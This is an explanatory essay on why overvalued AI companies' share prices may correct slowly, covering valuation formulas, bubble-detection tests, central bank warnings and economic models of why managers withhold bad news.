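# Why valuations of AI companies may correct slowly: hidden information, incentives to hype and misallocated capital

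## What a valuation is, and three ways its correction can be slow

A company's valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, calculated by multiplying its share price by its number of shares. Valuations of companies that build and sell artificial intelligence have become very large. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

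People disagree about whether AI companies are overpriced. If they are, the error could last for years. Bad news may reach investors late, prices may lag behind what some investors already know, and money may stay where investors put it long after prices have fallen. Here, a correction means that the gap between a company's price and its worth closes. The financial press uses the same word for any fall of more than 10% from a recent high, whether or not the earlier price was wrong.

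### The layers of the industry

AI companies fall into layers, and one layer's revenue is largely another layer's cost.

Chipmakers supply the processors. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Nvidia and its rivals AMD and Broadcom are listed companies, so anyone can buy their shares on a stock exchange, and they must publish accounts every quarter.

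Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, and they too are listed. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

Neoclouds are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, a listed neocloud, increased its quarterly revenue by 168% to $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). One analyst still called the company "a structurally challenged business".

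Model developers train the AI systems themselves. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains private and may list in 2027. It ended November with about $50 billion of annualized revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). Annualized or "run-rate" revenue is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a full year, rather than revenue earned over an actual year.

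Application start-ups build products for customers such as lawyers, programmers and call centers, usually on top of someone else's model. Most are private, and American law does not require private companies to publish accounts, so the financial figures in circulation are mostly ones the start-ups chose to announce.

The boundaries between the layers are loose. Google is a hyperscaler, a model developer and a supplier of its own AI chips. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centers (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). When a customer uses a supplier's money to buy from that supplier, economists call it circular financing. Every layer ultimately depends on what businesses and consumers will pay for AI, so misjudging that demand can misprice companies in every layer at once.

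### What a company is worth

A company's fundamental value is the present value of the cash it is expected to pay its owners. Present value accounts for money later being worth less than money now. For example, $110 next year is worth $100 today to an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk. That 10% is the discount rate, which is the interest rate on a safe loan, such as one to the US government, plus something extra for risk.

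Suppose a company will pay its owners an amount D next year, and that the payment will then grow at a constant rate g forever. With a discount rate r, the payments are worth

D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as growth is below the discount rate the terms shrink, and the endless sum comes to something simple:

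price = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

If a company will pay out $4 billion next year, and its payouts grow 6% a year with a discount rate of 10%, it is worth 4/0.04, or $100 billion. At 7% growth it would be worth 4/0.03, or $133 billion, and at 5% it would be worth $80 billion. Nobody can predict a company's growth over the coming decades to within one percentage point. The value becomes even more sensitive as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, reaching $200 billion at 8% growth and $400 billion at 9%. This is one reason why shares in fast-growing companies swing so much.

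The discount rate matters as much. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.01% on 4 December, according to the Associated Press in Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). If that yield rose by a percentage point and investors raised their discount rate from 10% to 11%, the company in the example would lose a fifth of its value without any news about its business.

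The formula fits AI companies badly, because most of them pay their owners little or nothing now and grow at rates that cannot last. Anthropic's quarterly revenue went from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion five quarters later, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who took the figures from the company's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Analysts typically forecast such a company's cash year by year for a decade or so, and apply the formula only to what comes afterward. Suppose the company in the example pays nothing for ten years and makes its first payment of $4 billion in year eleven. If payments then grow 6% a year, the company will be worth $100 billion in year ten, which is $38.6 billion today when discounted at 10% a year. If they grow 7% a year, it is worth $51.4 billion today. All of that value depends on guesses about payments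 more than ten years away.

Anthropic's first day on the market gives a feel for the scale. The company sold its shares at $83, and trading opened the next day at $111.50, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported. In the example above, one extra point of long-run growth is enough to produce a jump of that size. (It is not a clean measure of changed opinion, since banks often set the offer price below what buyers would pay.)

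### Mispricings, bubbles and bets that fail

A mispricing is a gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, given what someone could have known at the time. If a company has one chance in five of becoming worth $500 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, $100 billion is a fair price for it, leaving discounting aside. Buyers at that price will lose everything four times out of five, even though they paid a fair price. To show that they overpaid, a critic would have to show that the chance of success was lower, say one in ten, and that the evidence for this existed when they bought. In that case the company was worth $50 billion and they paid double.

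"Someone" includes the company's own managers. Many economists who test whether markets work well count only public information, and by that standard a price that doesn't reflect a secret is not wrong. A standard that also counts private information is more useful for studying slow correction, because a price can be badly wrong even when every outside buyer reasons perfectly from what the company has published.

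A bubble is a mispricing sustained by buyers who expect to resell at a higher price. Such a buyer may agree that a company is worth $50 billion but buy shares at a $100 billion valuation because they expect to sell at $120 billion next year. Other mispricings occur because buyers believe a mistaken forecast and would be content to hold the shares for good. Better information should correct a mistaken forecast, but it may do little to a bubble whose buyers already doubt that the company is worth the price and plan to resell.

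The success of AI would not show that the valuations were right, because a technology can benefit society even if shareholders who bought at the top never recover their money. Croucher argued that AI can thrive even while many of the companies financing it falter. There is a large separate literature on whether and how anyone can tell a mispricing from a reasonable gamble in advance.

Calling a price wrong requires a theory of the right price. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out that any test of whether investors price assets correctly also tests the researcher's model of the correct price. If the test fails, either the investors or the model may be at fault, and we cannot tell which from the data. No test entirely avoids this difficulty, known as the joint hypothesis problem.

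Suppose the company in the earlier example, which will pay $4 billion next year with growth of 6%, trades at $133 billion. An analyst who uses a discount rate of 10% values it at $100 billion and considers the shares overpriced by a third. A colleague who thinks the business is safer uses 9%, gets 4/0.03, and considers the price exactly right. If the price then falls to $100 billion, the figures fit both the analyst's view that the price has corrected and the colleague's view that investors have become more nervous and now want 10%.

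CoreWeave's shares, for example, lost more than 40% in October 2026, according to trend.at's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). In November the company beat analysts' revenue forecasts and raised the bottom of its own forecast for the year from $12.4 billion to $13 billion. In October, investors may have corrected an excessive price, demanded more reward for risk, or panicked, and the revenue figures are compatible with all three explanations.

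Some claims about prices can be tested despite the joint hypothesis problem. For example, two shares with a claim on the same cash should have the same price under almost any model. Measuring how late information reaches investors doesn't require a theory of discount rates. If a company's managers had figures in March that investors first saw in December, the delay was nine months. It is therefore easier to measure such delays than to prove that a price is too high.

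### The three delays

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. When insiders know bad news about an overpriced company, three delays can slow the correction. The disclosure delay is the time between insiders learning the news and investors learning it. The price delay is the time between some investors learning it and the price fully reflecting it. The reallocation delay is the time between the price falling and money, equipment and workers moving to better uses.

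These are independent, as an invented example shows. Larkfield is a listed company that rents out AI chips. One January, its largest customer, which provides half its revenue, decides not to renew its contract. The table gives three versions of what happens next.

| What holds the correction up | Disclosure delay | Price delay | Reallocation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers keep quiet | 14 months | 1 day | 3 months |
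| Sceptics cannot bet against the shares | 1 day | 14 months | 3 months |
| Buildings and contracts tie the capital down | 1 day | 1 day | 4 years |

In the first case, the managers hope to find another customer and say nothing until the annual accounts come out the following March. The shares collapse that morning, and a rival buys the chips by June. In the second, the customer announces its decision itself. Some fund managers immediately understand what it means, but few Larkfield shares are available to borrow, so they cannot easily profit from a fall by short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Enthusiasts keep buying, and the price slides for over a year. In the third, the news is public and the share price is right within two days, but the capital is slow to move. Larkfield has half-built data centers that suit no other purpose, ten-year leases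 and enough cash to keep going, so four years pass before the last site closes or changes hands.

The harm also depends on the type of delay. While its price is too high, Larkfield can raise money cheaply. If investors value it at $100 billion after a funding round, the existing owners give up a tenth of the company to raise $10 billion. At $50 billion, they would give up a fifth. Disclosure delay and price delay therefore cause capital misallocation, meaning that new money goes where it yields less than it would elsewhere. During a reallocation delay, the price has already corrected, and the loss comes from equipment and people that stay in poor uses.

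The stages can overlap. Outsiders may infer trouble from falling chip rents before the company admits any, and managers who know the truth may quietly cancel a building project before the share price moves. A correction can also be slow to arrive but sudden when it does, as in the version where the managers keep quiet and the error lasts fourteen months, then disappears in a morning.

Two of the delays were visible at OpenAI in the autumn. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and again at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, Faisal reported. Insiders could see growth stall month by month, but investors learned of it only on the evening of 3 December, through a newspaper leak. The disclosure delay was therefore some weeks, and at most two months. The price delay was then extremely short for listed companies exposed to OpenAI.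 Shares in SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one trading session in Tokyo, and Newsday's market report attributed part of the swing to the leak. OpenAI itself has no daily share price. Its valuation changes when it raises money, and in early December it was trying to close a $20 billion round at $1.25 trillion, having already cut both figures.

### The argument as a chain

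The claim that AI valuations will correct slowly combines five premises:

1. Some AI companies are overpriced.
2. Their insiders know more about them than investors do.
3. Those insiders gain by staying quiet about bad news.
4. Sceptical investors cannot force the price down.
5. Capital is slow to move once the price has fallen.

Each of these claims is open to challenge. On overpricing, Croucher noted that even the European Central Bank, which warned of overbuilding, found that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations, though the same review found that most of them now spend more cash than their operations bring in. Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the claims about hidden knowledge and silence, because it disclosed for the first time the company's computing suppliers and the sums promised to them, about $800 billion in all. It also contained good news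 that the company had an incentive to publish, a fall in computing costs from $2.51 for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. SoftBank's day in Tokyo suggests that bad news does not always take a long time to reach prices.

A stronger claim requires more of the premises to be true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and that they are independent, which in reality they are not. The full claim, with all three delays long, requires all five premises, so its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A more modest claim is that some AI companies are overpriced and that at least one of the delays will be long. Hidden knowledge and silence together produce a disclosure delay, the weakness of sceptics produces a price delay, and slow capital produces a reallocation delay. The chance that none of these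 holds is (1 − 0.8²) × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.4%, so the modest claim has a probability of about 79%, almost the same as that of overpricing alone. Nearly all the doubt about the modest claim is therefore about whether some AI companies are overpriced, and the other four premises do not support that one.

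## Overvaluation, uncertainty and bubbles: can they be told apart in advance?

Uncertainty about a company's growth can justify a high share price, because it raises what the shares are worth even to a buyer who is not unusually optimistic about the company. Anyone who says AI companies are overpriced therefore has to show that uncertainty does not explain their prices.

### How uncertainty raises a fair price

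Suppose a company will pay its owners $1 a share next year, and investors use a discount rate of 10%. If the payments are certain to grow 5% a year, the formula for a growing stream of cash gives a value of 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or $20. Now suppose investors do not know the growth rate. They think it will be either 2% or 8%, with equal chances, so they still expect 5% on average. At 2% the share is worth 1/0.08, or $12.50. At 8% it is worth 1/0.02, or $50. The average of the two values is $31.25.

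The fair price has risen by more than half, even though average expected growth is unchanged. This is because three extra points of growth add $30 to the value, whereas three fewer points take away only $7.50. The effect strengthens quickly as the range of possible growth rates widens.

| Possible growth rates, equally likely | Value at the low rate | Value at the high rate | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
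| 5% for certain | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 4% or 6% | $16.67 | $25.00 | $20.83 |
| 3% or 7% | $14.29 | $33.33 | $23.81 |
| 2% or 8% | $12.50 | $50.00 | $31.25 |
| 1% or 9% | $11.11 | $100.00 | $55.56 |

If news then shows that growth will be 2%, the price drops from $31.25 to $12.50. Shareholders lose 60% of their money even though $31.25 was the right price given what investors knew. Good news would have raised the price by the same 60%. An analyst who puts the earlier price of $31.25 into the formula as though growth were certain gets a growth rate of 6.8%, and may conclude that investors are far too optimistic when they expect only 5%.

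Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi developed this argument in papers of 2003, 2006 and 2009. The last of these, *Technological revolutions and stock prices*, also gives a reason why shares in a new technology may fall even if the technology succeeds. In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) writing in their own name, apply this reasoning to AI. They explain that a new technology is at first like a small experiment, and investors can protect themselves against its failure by holding many other shares. As adoption spreads, a failure would hurt the whole economy at once. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

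The example also shows this. Suppose that, as the technology spreads, investors raise their discount rate from 10% to 11%, while good news about growth leads them to raise the chance of 8% growth from 50% to 60%. The fair price becomes 0.6 × 1/0.03 + 0.4 × 1/0.09, or $24.44, which is 22% lower than before despite the good news.

Andersson and colleagues offer a behavioral explanation alongside this rational one: overconfident investors bid prices up beyond fundamentals, and prices may fall even more sharply once the confidence fades. Since both explanations end in a fall, they conclude that a "correction" of current valuations, as the press uses the word, is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. But selling pays on average only if prices are too high. If prices are fair, they already reflect the risk of a fall, and a seller gives up possible gains worth as much as the losses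 avoided. A fall can even be the most likely outcome at a fair price, if the less likely gain is large enough, so a predicted fall is not evidence of overpricing. Andersson and colleagues add that nobody can know the timing in advance.

The argument from uncertainty also has a weakness, because it can justify almost any price. As the higher growth rate in the table approaches the discount rate, the fair price rises without limit. Someone who defends AI valuations this way needs independent evidence that the uncertainty is large enough to justify the price. Large price swings are one piece of such evidence, since news about growth should move a share's price a lot when its growth is uncertain.

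Even a crash does little to settle whether a price was fair. Suppose the market put the chance of 8% growth at 50%, and a critic put it at only 25%. The critic would have valued the share at 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 12.50, or $21.88, and considered the market price 43% too high. If growth then turns out to be 2%, which the critic thought 75% likely and the market 50%, an onlooker who began undecided should put the probability that the critic was right at only 60%. If ten independent companies all disappointed, the odds would rise to about 58 to 1 in the critic's favor. AI companies all rely on the same demand for AI, so ten of them disappointing together would be much weaker evidence, and better evidence has to come from many separate booms.

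### What followed earlier run-ups

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You looked for such evidence in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), which examines what happened to industries after their share prices rose sharply. The title refers to Eugene Fama, who has long doubted that anyone can identify a bubble before it ends. According to Wang and Chen's summary in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), the study found that a sharp run-up predicts a higher probability of a crash, though not necessarily low average returns. A crash is more likely when the run-up comes with high volatility and heavy issuance of new shares.

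These findings are compatible because the industries that escape a crash may keep rising. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the industries with a run-up later lose 40% and the other half gain 60%. An investor who held equal amounts of each would earn 10%, an ordinary return, even though each industry had an even chance of crashing. Fama would be right that the run-up gave no reason to sell. But a bank that had lent to companies in these industries would have reason to worry, because a lender gains nothing extra when shares soar and may lose a lot when they collapse.

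So history can indicate in advance that a large fall has become more likely. It can't show whether assets are mispriced, which is what investors usually ask, because a large fall can also follow a fair bet that fails.

Both warning signs, share issuance and volatility, are present in AI shares. With SpaceX already listed and Anthropic about to follow, the ECB warned that a wave of large listings could signal late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). But for any single company, issuance is a weak sign. Anthropic has such large commitments to computing suppliers that it would need outside money even if its shares were cheap. Volatility is ambiguous too, because a fairly priced company with very uncertain growth would also have a volatile share price.

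Results about whole industries are also hard to apply to AI because commentators tend to pick out the companies whose shares have risen most, such as Nvidia, and a group chosen that way will always look like a run-up.

### Testing prices for explosive growth

Other researchers study the path of the price, because a bubble that rests on resale has to grow in proportion to its size. Suppose a share's future payments are worth $100, but it sells for $120 because buyers expect to resell it. The extra $20 brings in no cash, so investors will pay it only if they expect it to grow by the 10% a year that they could earn elsewhere. If they also see a 20% chance each year that the bubble bursts and the extra vanishes, it has to grow by 37.5% in every year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. After four such years the $20 has become $71. The more likely buyers think a burst is, the faster the bubble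 must grow while it lasts.

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a test for such growth in 2015, extending an earlier one by Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu.

1. The researcher models each day's price as δ times the previous day's price plus a random shock. (The full equation adds a constant and some recent price changes.)
2. If δ is exactly 1, the price follows a random walk, in which shocks accumulate without any tendency to speed up. If δ is greater than 1, the price is explosive: each day's rise is proportional to the level already reached. At δ = 1.02 the price would double about every 35 days.
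3. The researcher estimates δ from a stretch of data and calculates how far the estimate lies above 1, allowing for its margin of error.
4. To judge whether that distance is unusual, the researcher simulates many random walks and finds the level that only a few of them, such as 5%, exceed by chance. This is the threshold.
5. The researcher repeats the calculation over many stretches of data. The earlier test always began on the same day and extended the stretch one day at a time, so an early boom and crash could hide a later boom. The 2015 test varies both the start and the end, and uses the largest result.
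6. To date an episode, the researcher considers each day in turn and examines all the stretches that end on it. The episode begins when the largest result rises above the threshold, and ends when it drops below again.

An explosive price does not prove there is a bubble, because the company's business may be growing explosively too. Nvidia's quarterly revenue, for example, rose by 42% between the first and third quarters of its 2027 financial year. Wang and Chen, who make this point about young technologies, recommend running the test on the price-to-sales ratio, or on the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value, as well as on the price itself.

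Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, ran a test from this family on the daily share prices of twelve technology and chip companies. Earlier versions assume that a share's volatility is constant, so a few turbulent months can look like explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells allow volatility to change and set their thresholds by simulation. They count an episode only if the result stays above the starting threshold for at least two months. The table gives the dates they found, and whether they classified each share as exuberant over the whole period from 2022 to 2026.

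| Company | Dates of explosive growth | Exuberant in 2022–2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still open when the data ended | Yes |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still open when the data ended | Yes |
| Micron | From October 2025, still open when the data ended | Yes |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 | Yes |
| Broadcom, Palantir | Short episodes | Yes |
| ASML, Meta | Short episodes | No |
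| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 | No |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None that lasted | No |

They found no exuberance in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, which suggests that the explosive growth was confined to particular companies, mostly chipmakers and their suppliers.

These dates are uncertain. The older test classified eleven of the same twelve shares as exuberant, rather than six, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher treats volatility. Sarkar and Wells also give two sets of dates for Nvidia, one of which, in their charts, is January to August 2024. A random walk has a 10% chance of exceeding their starting threshold, so testing twelve shares once would produce about one false alarm. When they estimated δ for each company with a 95% margin of error, only Micron's range lay entirely above 1.

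Strangely, the threshold for the end of an episode is five times as high as the threshold for the start. With 1,000 days of data, the end threshold is about 3.5 and the start threshold about 0.7, so a share with a result of 2 meets the conditions for both at the same time. This may be one reason why several episodes were short.

The test marks the end of an episode when the price stops accelerating, which doesn't mean that the price will crash or return to its old level. Nvidia's shares traded at about $147 in November 2024, two months after the supposed bubble had ended and roughly eight times their price in January 2023. By March 2026 the company was worth about $4.5 trillion.

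Timing is the other problem. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995 and its collapse to September 2000. A crash did eventually come, but the April 1995 signal preceded the March 2000 peak by nearly five years, and even at its October 2002 low, the index was above its April 1995 level. An investor who sold on the signal and stayed out would have done worse than one who held throughout.

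### Which layers might be overpriced

The firm-by-firm results fit the idea that only some parts of the industry are overpriced. Wang and Chen hypothesize that evidence of a bubble should be stronger in private AI valuations, application software and speculative data center projects than in profitable infrastructure companies. Customers of application start-ups can often leave easily, and a developer may borrow for many years to build a data center whose chips become outdated much sooner. The leading chipmakers, by contrast, already have high margins and large revenues.

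Wang and Chen propose a way to test the hypothesis but report no new data. They would group companies by layer, estimate a fundamental value for each under several scenarios, and measure the gap between price and estimate. They would then test whether this gap, combined with explosive-price tests and measures of hype, predicts later price falls. They judge from existing evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

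Sarkar and Wells found the strongest signals among chipmakers, where Wang and Chen expect weak ones. This does not refute the hypothesis, because Sarkar and Wells tested prices alone, while the hypothesis concerns what remains of the price after allowing for revenue and margins. Sarkar and Wells also could not test the layers that Wang and Chen suspect most, because their test needs hundreds of daily prices and a start-up's valuation changes only when it raises money. Anthropic's shares have traded too briefly for the test.

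The proposed gap between price and estimated value also depends on how the analyst treats uncertainty. In the earlier example, an analyst who assumes growth of exactly 5% values the share at $20 and finds that the market price of $31.25 is 56% too high. Another who allows for growth of either 2% or 8% finds no gap. Wang and Chen accept that a large gap does not prove a bubble, because the estimate may leave out growth that the company has a real chance of achieving. They would look for a gap that persists and widens while the company's sales remain weak.

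Even a highly profitable chipmaker is overvalued if investors treat profits from a shortage as permanent. A few hyperscalers and model developers account for much of the demand for AI chips. Wang and Chen note that customers may order more than they need during a shortage, which creates revenue that disappears once supply catches up.

### Official warnings and the case from earnings

Central banks have become more worried about AI valuations over the past year. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that share valuations appeared stretched on a number of measures and that the risk of a sharp fall had increased (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*, 2025). In March 2026 it found valuations particularly stretched for US technology companies focused on AI (Financial Institutions News, *BoE publishes FPC record*, 2026). By July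 it thought they had become more stretched (AJ Bell, *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*).

In November, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies, and that circular financing makes it hard to gauge how much demand is genuine. The bank thought that financing worries or competition from cheaper AI models could upset those expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quoted the bank as citing "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI companies as a reason why prices might change abruptly.

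These are warnings about what a fall would do and what might set it off. The ambitious expectations behind a valuation may still be correct, and a central bank has good reason to prepare for a crash even when the chance of one is modest. Its warnings can also come very early, as The Irish Times noted in its headline *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014* (2026).

The measures behind such warnings have limits too. Andersson and colleagues observe that the American market is near its historical peak on the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. Averaging smooths out booms and recessions, but it also makes a company look expensive if its earnings have recently jumped. A company that earned $1 a share for eight years, then $4, then $8, has a ten-year average of $2.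 At a price of $160 its ratio is 80, though the shares cost only 20 times the latest earnings. The ratio of 20 is the better guide if earnings stay at $8, but 80 may be closer if a shortage caused the jump.

People who think AI valuations are reasonable point to recent earnings, and even the ECB found that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. The Bundesbank's *Financial markets* (2026) attributed the rise in risky assets partly to higher earnings expectations, alongside a greater appetite for risk and the AI boom. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Syz Group's *What happened last week?* reported that share prices had reached records while the ratio of prices to expected earnings had edged down, because earnings had grown faster. This is a marketing document from an asset manager, but it also conceded that American shares remained expensive by historical standards.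 For 2025, CaixaBank Research's *Innovation, expectations and vertigo* found that earnings explained part of the rise in the S&P 500, but that the index had grown faster than profits.

The earnings record is strong evidence against the view that AI revenue is imaginary, but it is weaker support for share prices, which depend mostly on the distant future. In the example above, a share whose payments grow 8% a year is worth $50, and the first five years of payments contribute only about $4.40 of that. A company could therefore meet every forecast until 2031 and still have been badly overpriced in 2026. A falling ratio of price to expected earnings is even weaker evidence, because it falls whenever analysts raise their earnings forecasts by a larger percentage than the price rises, whether or not the higher forecasts are justified.

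## Why companies can stay silent about bad news

A company's managers usually know more about its future than its published earnings show. They may know, for instance, that a large customer is about to leave. When no law makes them publish such news, they can often keep it to themselves. Some early economists argued that they could not, because investors would assume the worst of any company that stayed silent, but later economists showed why this argument often fails.

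### The market for lemons

The theory starts with George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for Lemons" (a lemon is a bad car). In a version of his example, cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Owners know what their own car is worth, but buyers know only the range. At a price of $6,000, only people who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,500 to a buyer, so a buyer would lose $1,500 on average. At any price, the average car on sale is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

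A company selling new shares is in the same position as the car's owner. The result is rarely so extreme, and AI companies can raise money. But investors who cannot tell good companies from bad ones will pay a similar price for all of them, which is too much for the bad ones and too little for the good ones. Their suspicion also lowers what they will pay for any company. Hidden information therefore makes an industry overpriced only if investors underestimate how much bad news managers are hiding.

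### The unravelling argument

The owner of a good car can prove that it is good. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if proof costs nothing, almost every seller ends up providing it.

Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Managers know what their own company is worth and can publish proof of it. If they all stayed silent, investors would pay 50 for each company, so every manager whose company is worth more than 50 would publish. Investors would then know that a silent company is worth between 0 and 50, and would pay 25. Companies worth between 25 and 50 would now gain by publishing, which would push the price of a silent company down to 12.5. This would continue until only a company worth 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

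Smith gives a general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. If a silent company's price is P, managers stay silent only if their company is worth less than P. Investors who understand this will pay the average of all values below P, which is less than P. The price and the average can be equal only at the lowest possible value.

If this argument held for AI companies, investors would learn bad news at once, even if no law required companies to disclose it. The argument has five premises, and the table shows how well each holds.

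| Premise | Does it hold for AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Investors know that managers have the information | Yes for last month's revenue. Often not for a customer's plans or an unfinished training run |
| Managers can prove what they announce | Yes for audited accounts. Mostly not for run-rate revenue, which has no standard definition |
| Publishing costs nothing | No. Rivals and customers can use figures on costs and prices |
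| Managers want the highest possible share price now | Usually, if they are raising money. Less so at a private company between funding rounds |
| Investors assume the worst of a silent company | Doubtful |

Dye (1986) pointed out in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that managers learn about their companies by reading and drafting budgets. An auditor can check that a budget exists and adds up, but whether its forecast of AI demand is sensible is a matter of opinion. Much of what insiders know about an AI company is similarly hard to verify.

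The leak about OpenAI's stalled revenue is a small test of the last premise. Investors knew that OpenAI counted its revenue every month, so if they had assumed the worst when it published no new figure, the leak would not have surprised them. But if the leak helped cause the sudden fall in SoftBank's shares in Tokyo, as the press reported, SoftBank's investors had not taken OpenAI's silence as bad news.

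### When publishing helps rivals

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that a company can disclose information without harming itself. For example, a neocloud that reveals what its biggest customer pays for chips weakens its bargaining position with every other customer.

Suppose publishing reduces a company's value by 10. A company worth 70 that publishes will then sell for 60. Managers publish only if what is left after the cost is at least the price of a silent company. Let T be the value at which a manager is indifferent. The silent companies are those worth less than T, so investors pay T/2 for them, and

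T − 10 = T/2

which gives T = 20. Managers whose companies are worth less than 20 stay silent, and investors pay 10 for each of them. If the cost is 30, the threshold rises to 60. If it is 50 or more, nobody publishes anything.

Investors in this model know that the managers of silent companies have bad news, but not how bad it is. A company worth 2 and one worth 18 both sell for 10, so the prices of silent companies are right on average.

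Smith thinks that cost is the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information, and lists several studies of such cases. For example, companies black out parts of the contracts they must file with the regulator, and managers sometimes refuse to give analysts amounts, places or dates. The weakness of this explanation is that it assumes a fixed cost, while in reality the harm from publishing depends on the news. Smith also shows that models that include rivals' reactions give very different results depending on how the companies compete.

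### When investors cannot tell whether there is any news

Verrecchia's model doesn't explain why companies stay silent about news that rivals cannot use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) addressed this case, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis further in 1988. In their model, publishing is free, but managers may not have any news yet, and those who have none cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore pass for managers with no news by staying silent.

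The calculation goes as follows, with values again spread evenly from 0 to 100.

1. Let q be the chance that a manager is informed. The informed publish if their company is worth more than some threshold T, and otherwise stay silent.
2. A share 1 − q of all companies are silent because their managers know nothing. These are worth 50 on average.
3. A further share q × T/100 are silent because their managers are hiding bad news. These are worth T/2 on average.
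4. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average value of both:

   price of a silent company = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × T/100]

5. A manager whose company is worth exactly T is indifferent, so this price must equal T. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

   (1 − q)(50 − T) = qT²/200

If q is 0.5, this becomes T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and T is −100 + √20,000, or 41.4. If q is 0.9, it becomes 9T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and T is 24.0.

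| Chance that a manager is informed | Managers hide values below | Share of silent companies that are hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90% |

At any level of q, investors pay T for companies that are hiding bad news, which is twice what these companies are worth on average (T/2). Silent companies with nothing to hide are underpriced, since they are worth 50 on average. The two errors cancel, so the industry as a whole is again not overpriced.

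That changes if investors misjudge q. Suppose they think managers have an even chance of being informed, when the real chance is 90%. They pay 41.4 for a silent company, and managers hide any value below that. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 are silent because they have no news and 373 are hiding bad news. Together these 473 are worth 26.9 on average, so investors are paying 54% too much. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, also stresses that the success of hiding bad news depends on what the audience believes about the sender. Investors can learn from experience, because they would see 527 companies publish instead of the 293 they expected. But that requires a large group of comparable companies and some history, and the AI industry has little of either.

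Silence can protect a company's price less as time passes, because the longer the company goes without news, the likelier it is that its managers have learned something. In the same table, if investors raise their estimate of this probability, q, from 50% to 90% over a year, the price of a silent company falls from 41.4 to 24.0 without any announcement. Managers hiding a value of 30 would publish once investors' estimate of q passed about 82%, because the price of a silent company would then be below 30. Rational investors who judge q correctly therefore limit how long companies delay disclosure, except for the very worst news.

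Smith considers Dye's model a good fit for companies such as drug developers, whose trials produce results at times outsiders cannot predict. By the same reasoning, it should suit an AI developer training a new system. Dye's model fits revenue badly, because investors know that managers always have some idea of their revenue.

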